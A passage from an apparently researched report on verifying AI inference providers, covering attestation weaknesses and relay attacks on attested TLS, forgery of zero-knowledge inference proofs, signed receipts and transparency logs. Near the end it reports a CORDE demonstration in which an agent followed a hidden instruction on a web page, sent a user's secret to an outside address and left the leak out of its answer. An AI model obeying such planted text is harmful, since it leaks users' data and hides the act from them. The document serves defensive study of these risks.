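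Chuang and colleagues reply that many applications use this hardware specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone run a server anywhere if it presents a valid attestation. For these networks, a warning about physical access removes the guarantee they wanted. The networks' behaviour supports this reading. According to the same assessment, whose author works at a company building such a network, every network that published a response either already controlled who could join or began to do so.

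Consumer services make similar promises. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that nobody outside a conversation can read the messages that its AI features process, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". Trail of Bits (2026), which Meta hired to review the system, states that the system's guarantees should hold against privileged insiders, including Meta engineers. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, objects that these insiders are the people most likely to have both the resources and access to the hardware.

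Each side is right about a different attacker. If the clinic's provider rents machines from a large cloud company, a rogue engineer at the provider can't walk into the data centre, and attestation still limits what that engineer can do remotely. If the provider owns the machines, the chipmaker's warning applies to the person the clinic most wants to stop. The clinic can't tell from an ordinary TDX quote which of these situations it is in.

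### A genuine machine and the wrong connection

An attacker may be able to borrow a genuine attestation instead of forging one. The clinic's software connects to the provider through TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The two sides agree on encryption keys in an opening exchange called the handshake. Attested TLS adds an attestation so that the client can verify that the encrypted connection ends inside a protected machine. This works only if the attestation belongs to the same connection as the keys.

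In a relay attack, the clinic connects to the attacker's machine, which obtains fresh evidence from a genuine one and passes it on. The clinic verifies the genuine machine, then encrypts the patient's file for the attacker. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the genuine machine answers the clinic's current challenge.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, summarize an analysis of systems that send the evidence during the handshake. The document is a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, and the research paper behind it has passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a security conference. They used ProVerif, another program that checks mathematical models of protocols, to test seven ways of binding evidence to a connection:

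1. the random number the client sends in the TLS handshake
2. a separate random number for the attestation
3. a value that TLS derives early in the handshake
4. the server's public key
5. the attestation number and the early value
6. the attestation number and the public key
7. the attestation number, the early value and the public key

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The draft distinguishes three bindings, each stronger than the last: to the secret that both sides first compute, to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and to the keys that encrypt the data. Sardar and colleagues conclude that evidence sent during the handshake may never achieve the third on its own. The evidence has to be sent before the exchange is complete, but the keys that protect the patient's file depend on the completed exchange.

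The attack is demanding because the attacker first needs the genuine machine's short-lived TLS key. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which records the flaw in one affected product, Cocos AI, describes relay attacks that use a key extracted from the machine. It rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 but classes the attack as highly complex. Sardar and colleagues stress that the attack doesn't require physical access. Bad random numbers could also make a key predictable, and they point to AMD processors that sometimes returned insufficiently random values while reporting success. They don't claim that this defect has compromised any attested TLS product.

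Several developers have changed their software since the disclosure. Cocos AI had tied its evidence to the server's public key but not to the individual session. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic announced a new design with the second of the three bindings. Cocos AI published two more advisories in August 2026, both with a severity of 9.1. Privasys stopped using evidence during the handshake in two of its libraries in September. An industry consortium archived its example implementation in July, and one vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn by its authors the next day.

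Meta's AI system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast were still vulnerable, according to a September 2026 draft by Sardar and colleagues. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar adds that the Trail of Bits review of Meta's system missed the relay attacks. That review took 12 engineer-weeks and found 28 other issues, including eight high-severity ones, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*. Evidently, a thorough audit can miss a flaw in how two sound components fit together.

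The fix that Sardar and colleagues recommend is to finish the handshake first and then request evidence tied to the completed connection. Their own proposal for doing this was still undergoing formal analysis when Sardar described it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another approach, called TLSLatch. In each full handshake of the usual kind, the server picks a secret number y and sends the public value Y = gʸ. TLSLatch puts this hash into the evidence:

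b = H(server role, group, Y)

The clinic calculates b from the Y it received and compares it with the attested value. An attacker who sends its own Y would need an attestation for it, but TLSLatch attests only values from live connections on the protected machine. An attacker who passes on the genuine Y can't read the traffic without the secret y.

Sardar and colleagues argue that evidence must include a secret that both ends share, but Y is public. TLSLatch checks where Y came from to make up for this. That seems adequate if the check works and y stays secret, but an attacker who can extract one short-lived key from a machine might also be able to extract y.

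*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, a company in the industry, objects to headlines that called the core of the technology broken. It argues that the researchers broke one protocol construction, not the hardware or attestation in general. The distinction is fair and matters to the clinic because a software update can repair a faulty protocol but not the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits.

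### What the remedies ask the clinic to trust

A better connection protocol doesn't stop a provider with a forged quote. Most remedies for forgery are attempts to show where the processor is or who looks after it, since it is hard to fit an interposer to a guarded machine.

Operator endorsement is the simplest version. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the chipmaker's certificate. Sakurai's design, called TEE Anchor, has a cloud company sign a certificate for the identifier of each machine it manages. The clinic checks the quote as usual and then confirms that the processor's identifier matches one of these certificates. A quote signed with a key stolen from a server in the provider's back room fails this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the back-room processor, which the cloud company has not certified. The extra check took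 about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines. The cloud company can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

Intel and AMD have their own versions. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work much like TEE Anchor but only with Intel's technology. An assessment earlier in 2026 described the tools for these endorsements as unfinished, but Sakurai reported in September that Intel now ships the tools with its attestation software. AMD gives each registered cloud company a signing key that shows a quote came from that company's machines. Other operators appear unable to get one.

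At the time of that earlier assessment, Microsoft's Azure signed a statement that a protected machine ran in its cloud. Google did so for a managed service but not for ordinary protected virtual machines, so someone could run Google's published firmware on their own machine and produce a quote that looked the same as one from Google's cloud. Amazon's Nitro system signs its attestations with its own key, but it doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

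Data Center Execution Assurance uses a second component, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), to provide evidence of location. The TPM stores keys and signs measurements. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the attestation links it to the protected machine. Sakurai notes that this takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and exposes the clinic to attacks on the TPM, some of which need no physical access.

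A clinic or its auditor could also accept only processors on a list. In a project called Proof of Cloud, people verify that a given provider holds particular machines. Such lists can include small hosting companies that don't issue endorsements, but somebody has to inspect every processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that the project's public register wasn't yet searchable.

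Non-deterministic encryption would address the weakness itself, because the same value would give a different ciphertext after each write and the recordings would no longer show which values recur. Chuang and colleagues say that encrypting a terabyte of memory this way needs more research. It would also require new processors. A full repair would probably also have to restore servers' lost protection against altered and replayed memory.

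| Remedy | Whom or what the clinic has to trust, besides the chipmaker | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator endorsement | The operator, its guards and its list of machines | An insider opens an endorsed machine |
| Location evidence through a TPM | The cloud company and the TPM | An insider, or a flaw in the TPM |
| List of permitted processors | The inspectors and whoever keeps the list | Someone opens a machine before or after the inspection |
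| Non-deterministic memory encryption | Nobody new | Other flaws in the chip or its software |

Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach an endorsed machine, including those who tampered with it before delivery. An operator can reduce the risk of earlier tampering by resetting a new machine, which replaces any secrets that an earlier owner might have copied. The certificate cannot show whether guards kept attackers away from the machine.

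Endorsement therefore helps the clinic most when the endorser and the provider are separate companies. If the provider rents from a cloud company that endorses its own processors, the provider can forge an attestation only by getting physical access to one of them, probably with help from someone inside the cloud company. If the provider endorses machines in its own building, its signature adds little, because the provider is the party that might be forging attestations.

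The clinic could also send the same request to several independent operators. A single honest operator could reveal a tampered summary, if honest machines give matching results. But every operator would receive the patient's file, and each additional one would be another place it could be leaked or stolen.

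## Can a cryptographic proof of inference be forged?

With a cryptographic proof, the clinic would not have to trust a chipmaker or a data centre's guards. To get a false summary past the check, a provider would need to exploit a flaw in the mathematics, the equations that describe the model, the random numbers used in the check, or the program that runs it. Researchers have forged proofs in several systems since 2025, mostly by exploiting software bugs rather than flaws in the mathematics.

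### Turning a layer into equations

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, a limited set of numbers that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The simplest finite fields consist of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9, and −2 is another name for 99. Solberg's Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion.

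Suppose one unit of a model has weights 3 and −2 and receives activations 7 and 1. Its weighted sum is 3 × 7 − 2 × 1 = 19. A model that runs on whole numbers has to shrink such sums before they grow too large, for example by dividing by 4 and rounding, which gives 5. A field has no rounding. With p = 101, dividing 19 by 4 gives 30, because 4 × 30 = 120 = 101 + 19. The prover therefore supplies the rounded result y and a remainder r, and shows that

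19 + 2 = 4y + r, with r from 0 to 3 and y from −16 to 15

The extra 2 makes the division round to the nearest whole number. Only y = 5 and r = 1 satisfy all three conditions.

Some steps have no convenient equation, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to convert attention scores into proportions. For these steps, the designer publishes a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. Wang's NanoZK uses tables of 65,536 entries, while Sable uses one table of about 67 million rows.

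Cryptographers call the full set of additions, multiplications and checks an arithmetic circuit. It can be very large. For a 16,384-token input to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, Sable's execution trace has roughly 600 billion values, and the prover makes roughly 700 billion table lookups.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Multiplying matrices takes up most of a layer's computation. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without redoing it. Take these matrices, with a semicolon between the rows:

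A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 2], claimed C = [4 4; 10 9]

The last entry of C is wrong, since it should be 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8. The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 5), and multiplies B by r to get (6, 13). It then multiplies A by that result and gets (32, 70). If C were correct, multiplying C by r would give the same pair, but it gives (32, 75), so the verifier rejects C.

The two results differ by the second random number, so the test misses this error only when that number is 0. If the verifier draws from the 101 numbers of the small field, the chance of a miss is 1/101. If it draws only zeros and ones, the chance is 1/2, and ten independent tests reduce it to 1/1,024. For any wrong C, however many entries are wrong, a single test in a field of size |F| misses the error with probability at most 1/|F|.

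Freivalds' test saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two square matrices with 5,120 rows, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, takes about 134 billion multiplications by the ordinary method. Checking the product with Freivalds' test takes fewer than 79 million.

But the verifier has to hold A, B and C, and the clinic doesn't have the weights. The sumcheck protocol removes this requirement. The verifier uses its random numbers to mix the rows and columns of C into one value. If the random number for the rows is 3, it adds −2 times the first row to 3 times the second. If the random number for the columns is 5, it then adds −4 times the first column to 5 times the second. The claimed C gives 7, while the correct matrix gives −8.

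The verifier now needs to know whether 7 is right. Mixing the rows of A in the same way gives (7, 8), and mixing the columns of B gives (−8, 6). The true value is therefore a sum of two terms, 7 × (−8) + 8 × 6 = −8. The prover sends a quadratic formula g whose values at 0 and 1 should be these two terms. The honest formula is

g(X) = (7 + X)(−8 + 14X)

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals 7, so a cheating prover has to send a quadratic that differs from the real one. The verifier then draws another random number s and compares the prover's g(s) with the real value, which it can calculate from one mixed value of A and one of B. The prover opens the value for the weights from its commitment and proves that it is correct. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes this step with probability at most 2/101.

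A longer sum takes more rounds, each of which halves it. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. Solberg gives the general error bound as

nd / |F|

where n is the number of rounds and d is the degree of the formulas. For 13 rounds of quadratics in a field of 2.1 billion numbers, the bound is about one in 82 million. A provider that can practise in private could make that many attempts, so Sable draws these random numbers from a larger field with about 2^124 members.

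A proof system can check a whole model by chaining sumchecks. In the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the verifier starts with a claim about the output and reduces it, layer by layer, to claims about a few values of the input and the committed weights.

### The assumptions behind a soundness figure

Wang calculates a soundness error of about 3 × 10^-37 for a model with 32 layers. This figure assumes that the proof for each layer fails with probability at most 2^-128, which depends on the discrete logarithm problem being too hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve it, and anyone who had one could forge proofs for old summaries too. A clinic that needs evidence for decades would therefore want a trusted timestamp on each record. Sable's commitments rely on hash functions instead of the discrete logarithm problem.

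Every soundness figure also depends on a correct circuit, unpredictable challenges and a verifier program that follows the protocol. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) examine these assumptions in *SoK*, a survey of security vulnerabilities in SNARKs, which are short proofs that a verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. They criticize the common view that SNARKs are "just math" and that a system with a security proof is therefore secure in practice.

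Even when these assumptions are met, the proof shows only that the equations hold. Gong and colleagues built hollow models to overstate a model's size, and these pass verification with valid proofs rather than forged ones.

### Replacing the verifier's random numbers with a hash

Sumcheck works because the prover commits to each message before it sees the next random challenge. If the verifier sent these challenges itself, it would have to stay online, which is impractical for a provider with many customers and impossible for a record that someone checks a year later. *zkComposer* (2026), a paper on producing proofs for larger AI models, describes the standard solution, the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge, and the verifier later recalculates the same hashes.

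This is secure only if the hash covers everything that the challenge is supposed to test. In the matrix example, the program has to hash the claimed C before it derives the numbers 3 and 5. If it leaves C out, the prover knows both numbers before it chooses C. The check then looks only at one combination of C's four entries:

8c₁₁ − 10c₁₂ − 12c₂₁ + 15c₂₂ = −8

The correct matrix satisfies this equation, but so does one whose top row is 9 and 8 instead of 4 and 4. A prover who picks the incorrect matrix passes every time, because the rest of the proof concerns a correct value.

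*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, reports this kind of mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Most of them prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, and none is specifically an AI prover. OtterSec showed how an attacker could prove impossible statements, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. In the simplest cases, the attacker only had to solve a few linear equations.

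Expander matters most for AI because it proves arithmetic circuits with GKR, which several AI provers also use. Expander hashed the prover's messages but not the public input, which the verifier received separately. An attacker could choose a false output and then solve for a public input that made the check pass. If a clinic filled in its own prompt, a forger would have less of the public input to adjust, but the provider might be able to adjust any settings in it that only the provider supplies.

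All six teams have fixed the problems. Four did so within a week of OtterSec's report, Expander's developers finished in January 2026, and Ceno's finished in March, about four months after they learned of the flaw. Each fix took one or two lines of code.

OtterSec suggests several reasons why six teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the exchange between prover and verifier and leave the details of hashing to programmers. In a system with many modules, each team may assume that another module hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers look for data they can omit from the hash.

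Programmers can sometimes safely leave values out of the hash. Solberg stopped hashing the last batch of opened values in Sable because the verifier draws no more challenges after that point. For one layer, this cut the hashed data from 11 mebibytes to 1.5. But whether an omission is safe depends on the whole protocol, and a programmer working on one module may not know the rest.

Hashing everything still doesn't give an unconditional guarantee. As *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) recounts, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in 2025 that for any hash function, someone can construct a circuit, specific to that hash, for which a GKR-based proof system accepts a false statement. Security analyses usually treat the hash as a perfect source of randomness, as Solberg's does, but this simplification can fail for specially built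 circuits.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect practical attacks, because the vulnerable situations are still highly contrived. That seems right for a proof about a standard transformer, whose circuit follows from a published architecture. His assessment would be less reassuring if the provider wrote its own circuit and the clinic accepted it unread. An auditor could keep the provider from tailoring the circuit to the hash by using a public program to generate it from the architecture.

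### What a missing constraint allows

If the circuit permits a wrong answer, a forger can prove it without predicting any challenge. In the rounding example, if a programmer forgets to require that r lie between 0 and 3, the forger can claim that y is 50 instead of 5 by setting r to 23, because 4 × 50 + 23 = 223, which is 21 + 2 × 101. The forger can find a suitable r for any y. If the programmer limits r but forgets to limit y, the forger can still claim that y is 30, 55 or 81.

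The second omission is easy to make because the equation looks complete when read as ordinary whole-number arithmetic. It is more dangerous in a small field. In Sable, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit weights and activations can reach about 530 million, a quarter of p. A few further operations without range checks could push a value past p, and the equation would then hold in the field but not in ordinary arithmetic.

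Table lookups have a similar weakness. Sable confirms that every looked-up value comes from the table by comparing two sums of fractions. In a field, p copies of the same fraction sum to zero, so a value that isn't in the table would vanish from the sum if the prover used it exactly p times. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes more than 300p lookups, enough for a forger to do this. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 726 groups, each with fewer than p lookups, and checks each group separately.

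Solberg also built forgeries to test whether Sable's range checks are necessary. In one, the prover rescales a row of activations so that the numbers wrap around. The verifier rejects the proof, but accepts it once Solberg removes a single range check from both the prover and the verifier. Another forgery changes every token of a small test model's output, and it would pass if one inequality in the circuit were slightly looser. These were a developer's own experiments on small models. They show that one missing check in an AI prover's circuit can let a forgery pass, but not that anyone has cheated a customer this way.

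Solberg added two range checks per layer to close gaps left by missing checks, and made a small change to one rounding step. Together, these changes increased proof size by only about 0.5%.

Closed models need one more check because Sable's soundness proof assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. An auditor can confirm this for an open model from the published file, but a provider with secret weights would have to prove it once for each release. Without that proof, the provider could commit to huge weights that make sums wrap around.

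### Errors in the checking program

A bug in the clinic's verifier program can make a sound protocol useless. For example, NanoZK's layer-by-layer verifier has to compare commitments to confirm that the activations leaving one layer are the ones entering the next. If a programmer left out one of these comparisons, a provider could replace the activations between those two layers, and both layers' proofs would still be valid.

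Ordinary testing is poor at finding such bugs. OtterSec points out that most tests run an honest prover and random changes to a proof almost never produce a successful forgery. Sable's tests corrupt each message of a proof in turn and confirm that the verifier rejects the result. These tests catch a verifier that ignores a message altogether, but a forger who solves the equations changes several values in a coordinated way, so Solberg's hand-made forgeries are probably more informative tests.

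Machine-checked proofs can rule out some mistakes completely. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates* uses one for the core of its argument that a GKR protocol is sound. But the result assumes a live verifier whose challenges are uniform and independent. The proof doesn't cover the Fiat–Shamir step or check that the running program derives its challenges properly. All six bugs OtterSec reported were in the Fiat–Shamir step.

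Solberg describes a broader effort at Anthropic on FlashProve, a separate system from Song's FlashProve-Next. The team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. They tested its C++ and graphics-processor programs but didn't prove them correct. A clinic using FlashProve could be confident in the design but would still depend on ordinary software testing for the program that accepts proofs.

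Better programming tools reduce the risk further. OtterSec recommends code that automatically hashes every message as the prover sends it, so programmers can't forget one. This doesn't cover data that reaches the verifier by another route. Binius64 was built largely around this approach but still failed to hash the public input in time.

A second verifier, written from the specification by people who haven't seen the first, would catch many coding errors. Sable has a slow reference verifier in Python and a faster version with a compiled core. But the faster one still uses Python for the protocol's logic, so the two could share a mistake.

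### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Even a flawless proof doesn't answer Song's objection that it covers a whole-number model rather than the floating-point model that served the customer. Solberg says that two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, approximate the model's non-linear functions without defining exactly which whole-number model the provider should serve.

Sable closes this gap by requiring the provider to serve the whole-number model itself. A provider that returned text from the usual 16-bit model and tried to prove it afterwards would almost always fail. On Wikipedia articles, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. If agreement at each position were independent, the chance of 400 matching tokens in a row would be far below one in a trillion. A clinical summary may be more predictable than an encyclopedia, but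 a single different token invalidates the proof.

The clinic then receives a provably correct run of a somewhat weaker model. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 88.6%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, while that of an ordinary 8-bit floating-point copy was only 0.7% higher.

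Test scores can also miss changes in how a model behaves. Solberg made a whole-number version of another model, Qwen3-32B, and gave it the same 1,319 mathematics problems as the original. The original began 92 answers by reasoning aloud in a chatty style, and the whole-number version began 527 that way. Its chatty answers were correct less often than its direct ones. So the clinic would have to repeat its test on the 500 old files with the exact model that the proof covers.

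More precision makes proofs slower. Much of Qwen2.5-32B's loss comes from rounding two sets of values in the attention mechanism to 8 bits. Using 12 bits would recover 37% of the loss in perplexity, but Solberg estimates it would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

Wang reports a much smaller loss for NanoZK. Replacing softmax and similar functions with tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001 in tests on six combinations of model and dataset. Perplexity measures average quality, so this result doesn't establish that a floating-point service and the proved model would return the same summary. They could still choose different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied.

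Whole-number models can also fail to give any provable answer when a value leaves its permitted range. Solberg looked for such failures in about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences of odd inputs, including random bytes and repeated injection phrases, and found none. This suggests that accidental failures are rare but doesn't rule out an input crafted to cause one.

The provider has a financial reason to prefer the floating-point model. On the same graphics card, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B generated text about as fast as an 8-bit floating-point version for a single request, but at 79% of that version's speed with 32 requests at once. A provider might therefore offer the whole-number model only to customers who ask for proofs, and the clinic's records would then provide no evidence about the service that everyone else gets.

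### From zkLLM to Sable

The table gives the conditions of each published measurement. Solberg reports the figures for zkLLM, from 2024, and zkGPT, from 2025.

| System | What the prover covered | Hardware | Proving time | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | One A100 graphics card | 803 s | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 with 124 million weights | A 16-core processor | 21.8 s | Yes |
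| NanoZK | One layer of a small transformer, 128 activations wide | One server processor, no graphics card | 94.2 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics card | 92.5 s | No |

These times don't show which design is fastest, because the models, inputs and machines differ and the proofs establish different things. Sable covers every rounding step and the choice of each token but, unlike the other three, doesn't hide the weights. NanoZK's row is for a single layer because Wang's machine ran out of memory on a wider one. From smaller measurements, Wang projects that a graphics card would need about 14 minutes for all 12 layers of GPT-2.

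In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) break a model into standard operations, design a zero-knowledge proof for each, and combine the proofs to fit different architectures. They report that their proofs are smaller and take less computation to verify, and that their system outperforms earlier ones that prove a whole model. The modular design should make new models easier to support, but it also creates more boundaries between modules, where OtterSec found that programmers forget to hash a value.

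Proof size depends on the model and on what the proof hides, not on the speed of the machine. A zkLLM proof is about 200 kilobytes. NanoZK's proofs are about 7 kilobytes per layer, or 83 kilobytes for the 12 layers of GPT-2. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 mebibytes. Because of that size, Solberg recommends it for auditors and plans a further stage that would compress it and hide the weights. Some components of that stage exist, but the zero-knowledge part doesn't yet.

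A small proof can still be slow to check. In NanoZK, verifying the attention part of one layer took 13 milliseconds at a width of 16 activations and 3.4 seconds at 256, although the proof barely grew. GPT-2 is three times as wide, at 768 activations. Sable's verifier checks all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B in about 19 seconds on one processor core.

FlashProve shows that an 18.8-megabyte proof can keep the roughly 400 billion weights of a much larger model secret. Under its default policy, however, each proof checks only one token. A clinic worried about one wrong dose in a 400-token summary would need the optional policy, which checks every token but applies a looser test to each.

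With its open model, the clinic could use Sable. For a patient file of 4,096 tokens, the proof should take about a minute and a half and cost about 6.4 cents at public prices. The clinic could then check the proof on its own computers, without a graphics card.

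## Can a genuine record be attached to the wrong output?

Suppose the clinic buys a Sable proof for every summary, and its software accepts the proof for a summary that lists a patient's warfarin dose as 5 mg. An hour later, someone changes the dose in the chart to 50 mg. The proof is still valid, but the text it covers is no longer in the chart. Attacks like this happen after generation and don't require access to the model. A clerk, a records vendor, a thief with a copied key or the provider can carry them out.

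### Six fields and the attacks they prevent

The simplest verification record is a signed receipt. The provider's software collects the facts about a response and signs them together:

record = Sign(sk, H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ Com(W) ‖ t ‖ n ‖ s)

Here sk is the provider's private key, H is a hash function, x is the assembled request, y is the complete output, Com(W) is the commitment to the weights, t is the time, n is the clinic's nonce, and s identifies the session and includes a hash of its earlier messages. The clinic hashes the texts it holds, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and checks the signature with the provider's public key. Proofs and attestations need to bind the same fields, so that changing any of them makes the record invalid.

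| Missing field | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Request | Put the summary of one patient's file, with its record, into another patient's chart |
| Full output | Change 5 mg to 50 mg, or delete the line about allergies |
| Model commitment | Pass off a cheaper model's summary as the work of the model the clinic tested |
| Time | Show another hospital a summary from March as if it were current, although the dose has changed since |
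| Nonce | Answer a new request with a stored summary and its old record |
| Session | Move the reply "Yes, continue" from a conversation about metformin to one about warfarin, if both ended with the same question |

Nobody could have guessed the nonce, so a record that contains it must date from after the clinic's request. A timestamp from an independent authority shows that the record existed by a certain time. Together, the nonce and the timestamp set the earliest and latest times the record could have been made. A date from the provider's own clock sets neither limit, because the provider can write any date.

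The provider could produce a new record without running a new computation. It could sign last week's summary again with today's nonce, or make a new proof from last week's execution trace. In Sable, the client's nonce can determine the sampling seed, which makes reuse harder because the new seed would usually have picked different tokens. If the model doesn't sample at random, the old answer to an identical request is also the correct new one, so reusing it does the clinic no harm.

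The fields also need clear boundaries. If software joins them without any, a dose of "5" followed by a quantity of "028" gives the same characters, and therefore the same hash, as a dose of "50" followed by a quantity of "28". Designers avoid this by recording each field's length or by using a format with only one way to write the same data.

### Edits, excerpts and missing records

A hash of the full output detects an edit only if someone compares it with the text again. The clinic's software should therefore repeat the comparison whenever a doctor opens the summary, not just when it arrives. But the match breaks whether a doctor corrects a spelling mistake or an attacker changes the text. To tell these edits apart, the clinic could keep the original text unchanged and store each correction separately, signed by whoever made it.

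An accurate quotation can mislead when it is taken out of context. A summary might state that a doctor suspected a penicillin allergy in 2019, and in the next sentence that a skin test ruled it out. If a referral letter quotes only the first sentence, the receiving hospital can't check it against a hash of the whole summary. The provider could build a Merkle tree over the numbered sentences and sign the root and the number of sentences. The hospital could then confirm that the quotation is sentence 7 of 24, but it wouldn't know that the allergy was ruled out in sentence 8. Sending the whole summary with every excerpt is better.

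Removing a record takes no skill. If a summary arrives without one, the hospital can't tell whether someone deleted the record or the provider never made it. Numbering records consecutively helps, but only someone who sees the whole series can notice that 412 is missing between 411 and 413. The clinic knows which summaries it ordered, so it can insist on a record for each, but a hospital that receives a single summary may not know to expect one.

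### Why a provider's receipt can't expose its own lie

If the provider runs an 8-bit copy of the model, it can still sign a receipt that contains the commitment to the 16-bit original. The signature check uses only the receipt and the provider's public key, and both are the same as an honest provider would have supplied, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Nor can the check detect a false entry for anything else the provider writes in the receipt, such as the time or the verdict of an output checker.

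Some proposed standards rely on this kind of self-reporting. Under an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the company that operates an AI agent issues the record of the agent's actions. The company's software captures the actions, puts them in a standard form, removes sensitive details and signs the result. The company must first register its signing key with a log service under its own name. Registration makes it harder for outsiders to impersonate the company, but doesn't stop the company from recording something that never happened.

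Receipts are still useful because they record which model the provider claimed to use. If an auditor later repeats the run with that model's real weights and gets different tokens, the provider can't deny having made the claim. Two receipts with the same nonce but different outputs would be evidence of misconduct or a stolen key even without a rerun. Receipts therefore deter a provider mainly if it expects audits.

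To catch the lie directly, the clinic needs evidence from something the provider doesn't control. Another IETF draft, from August 2026, combines signed action records with evidence from the machine's hardware, so a verifier can assess both together. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an IETF draft on conversation records, also builds on hardware evidence. The clinic would then depend on the hardware, which is vulnerable to having its attestation keys extracted.

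A thief who steals the provider's signing key can sign a false record in the provider's name, with all six fields filled in correctly. Revoking the key leaves the status of older records unclear. If the key is stolen in June and the provider discovers the theft in September, the thief can still sign a false summary and date it May. If every genuine record carries an independent timestamp, the clinic can reject the false one, because the thief can't get a May timestamp in September. Records from before the theft remain credible, but those from June onwards need other evidence that they are genuine.

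Keeping the key in protected hardware makes it harder to copy, but an intruder who can send that hardware false data to sign doesn't need a copy.

### Logs with two histories

Many systems keep their records in a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Changing one entry changes every later hash, so someone who can edit the file but can't sign it will be caught. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), the documentation of a program that checks and records AI agents' use of outside tools, warns that this isn't enough if the signing key is in ordinary software. Anyone who has the key can rewrite the entries, recalculate the hashes and sign the new chain, and only someone who had saved an earlier hash would notice.

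Transparency logs give outsiders such hashes. The log's operator puts each record, or a hash of it, into a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree with that root. A consistency proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones only at the end. If the operator deletes entry 40, it can't produce a consistency proof from any earlier root that covered the entry.

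For patient data, the log should hold only hashes, each computed from the data and a random value. If the random value were left out, anyone could discover a short answer such as "yes" by hashing likely answers until one matched.

A provider can show different readers different histories of a log and still pass both checks. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a split view. For example, the provider could show the clinic a log that includes a summary with a wrong dose, and show a regulator another log without it. Both logs grow properly, so each reader's proofs are valid. But the provider has to keep the readers on separate histories permanently, because no consistency proof can connect the two, and the readers would discover the split if they compared roots for the same date even once.

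Independent witnesses can make that comparison routine. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, at least one witness would have to sign both of any two conflicting roots, so the provider would have to corrupt or deceive that witness. Witnesses who also sign the time can prevent rollback to an old root.

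CORDE, a system by Shiina and colleagues, uses protected hardware instead of witnesses. It deals with agents that send private data outside, for example when the clinic's model includes a patient's details in a web search for drug interactions. The software must first log the exact contents, the recipient and the reason, and it must not send the data unless the log confirms the entry.

The provider runs this log in a separate protected area, where trusted code maintains the latest state. That prevents tampering within one log, but the provider could run two genuine logs that both pass attestation, write to one and show the clinic the other. To prevent this, each log generates its own key pair inside the protected area, and the public key identifies the log. Before sending a file, the clinic checks that the model's software is tied to a particular log key. Later, it accepts a response from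 the log only if the signature matches that key.

A second copy of the software could open saved conversations while the clinic is offline and report to a different log. To prevent this, CORDE's log holds the key that decrypts the conversations and releases it only to approved software tied to the same log.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with an agent that had access to a user's secret. A web page with a café's opening hours contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address, and the agent did so. Its answer mentioned only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing message. CORDE gave the user a way to discover the leak but did not prevent it. On a benchmark with frequent use of outside tools, logging added 0.44% to the time per task.

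CORDE assumes that the provider will avoid attacks users could detect, so users have to read the log. When the log returns an error, they may not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary crash. CORDE also assumes the chipmaker is trustworthy, so a forged attestation would defeat it.

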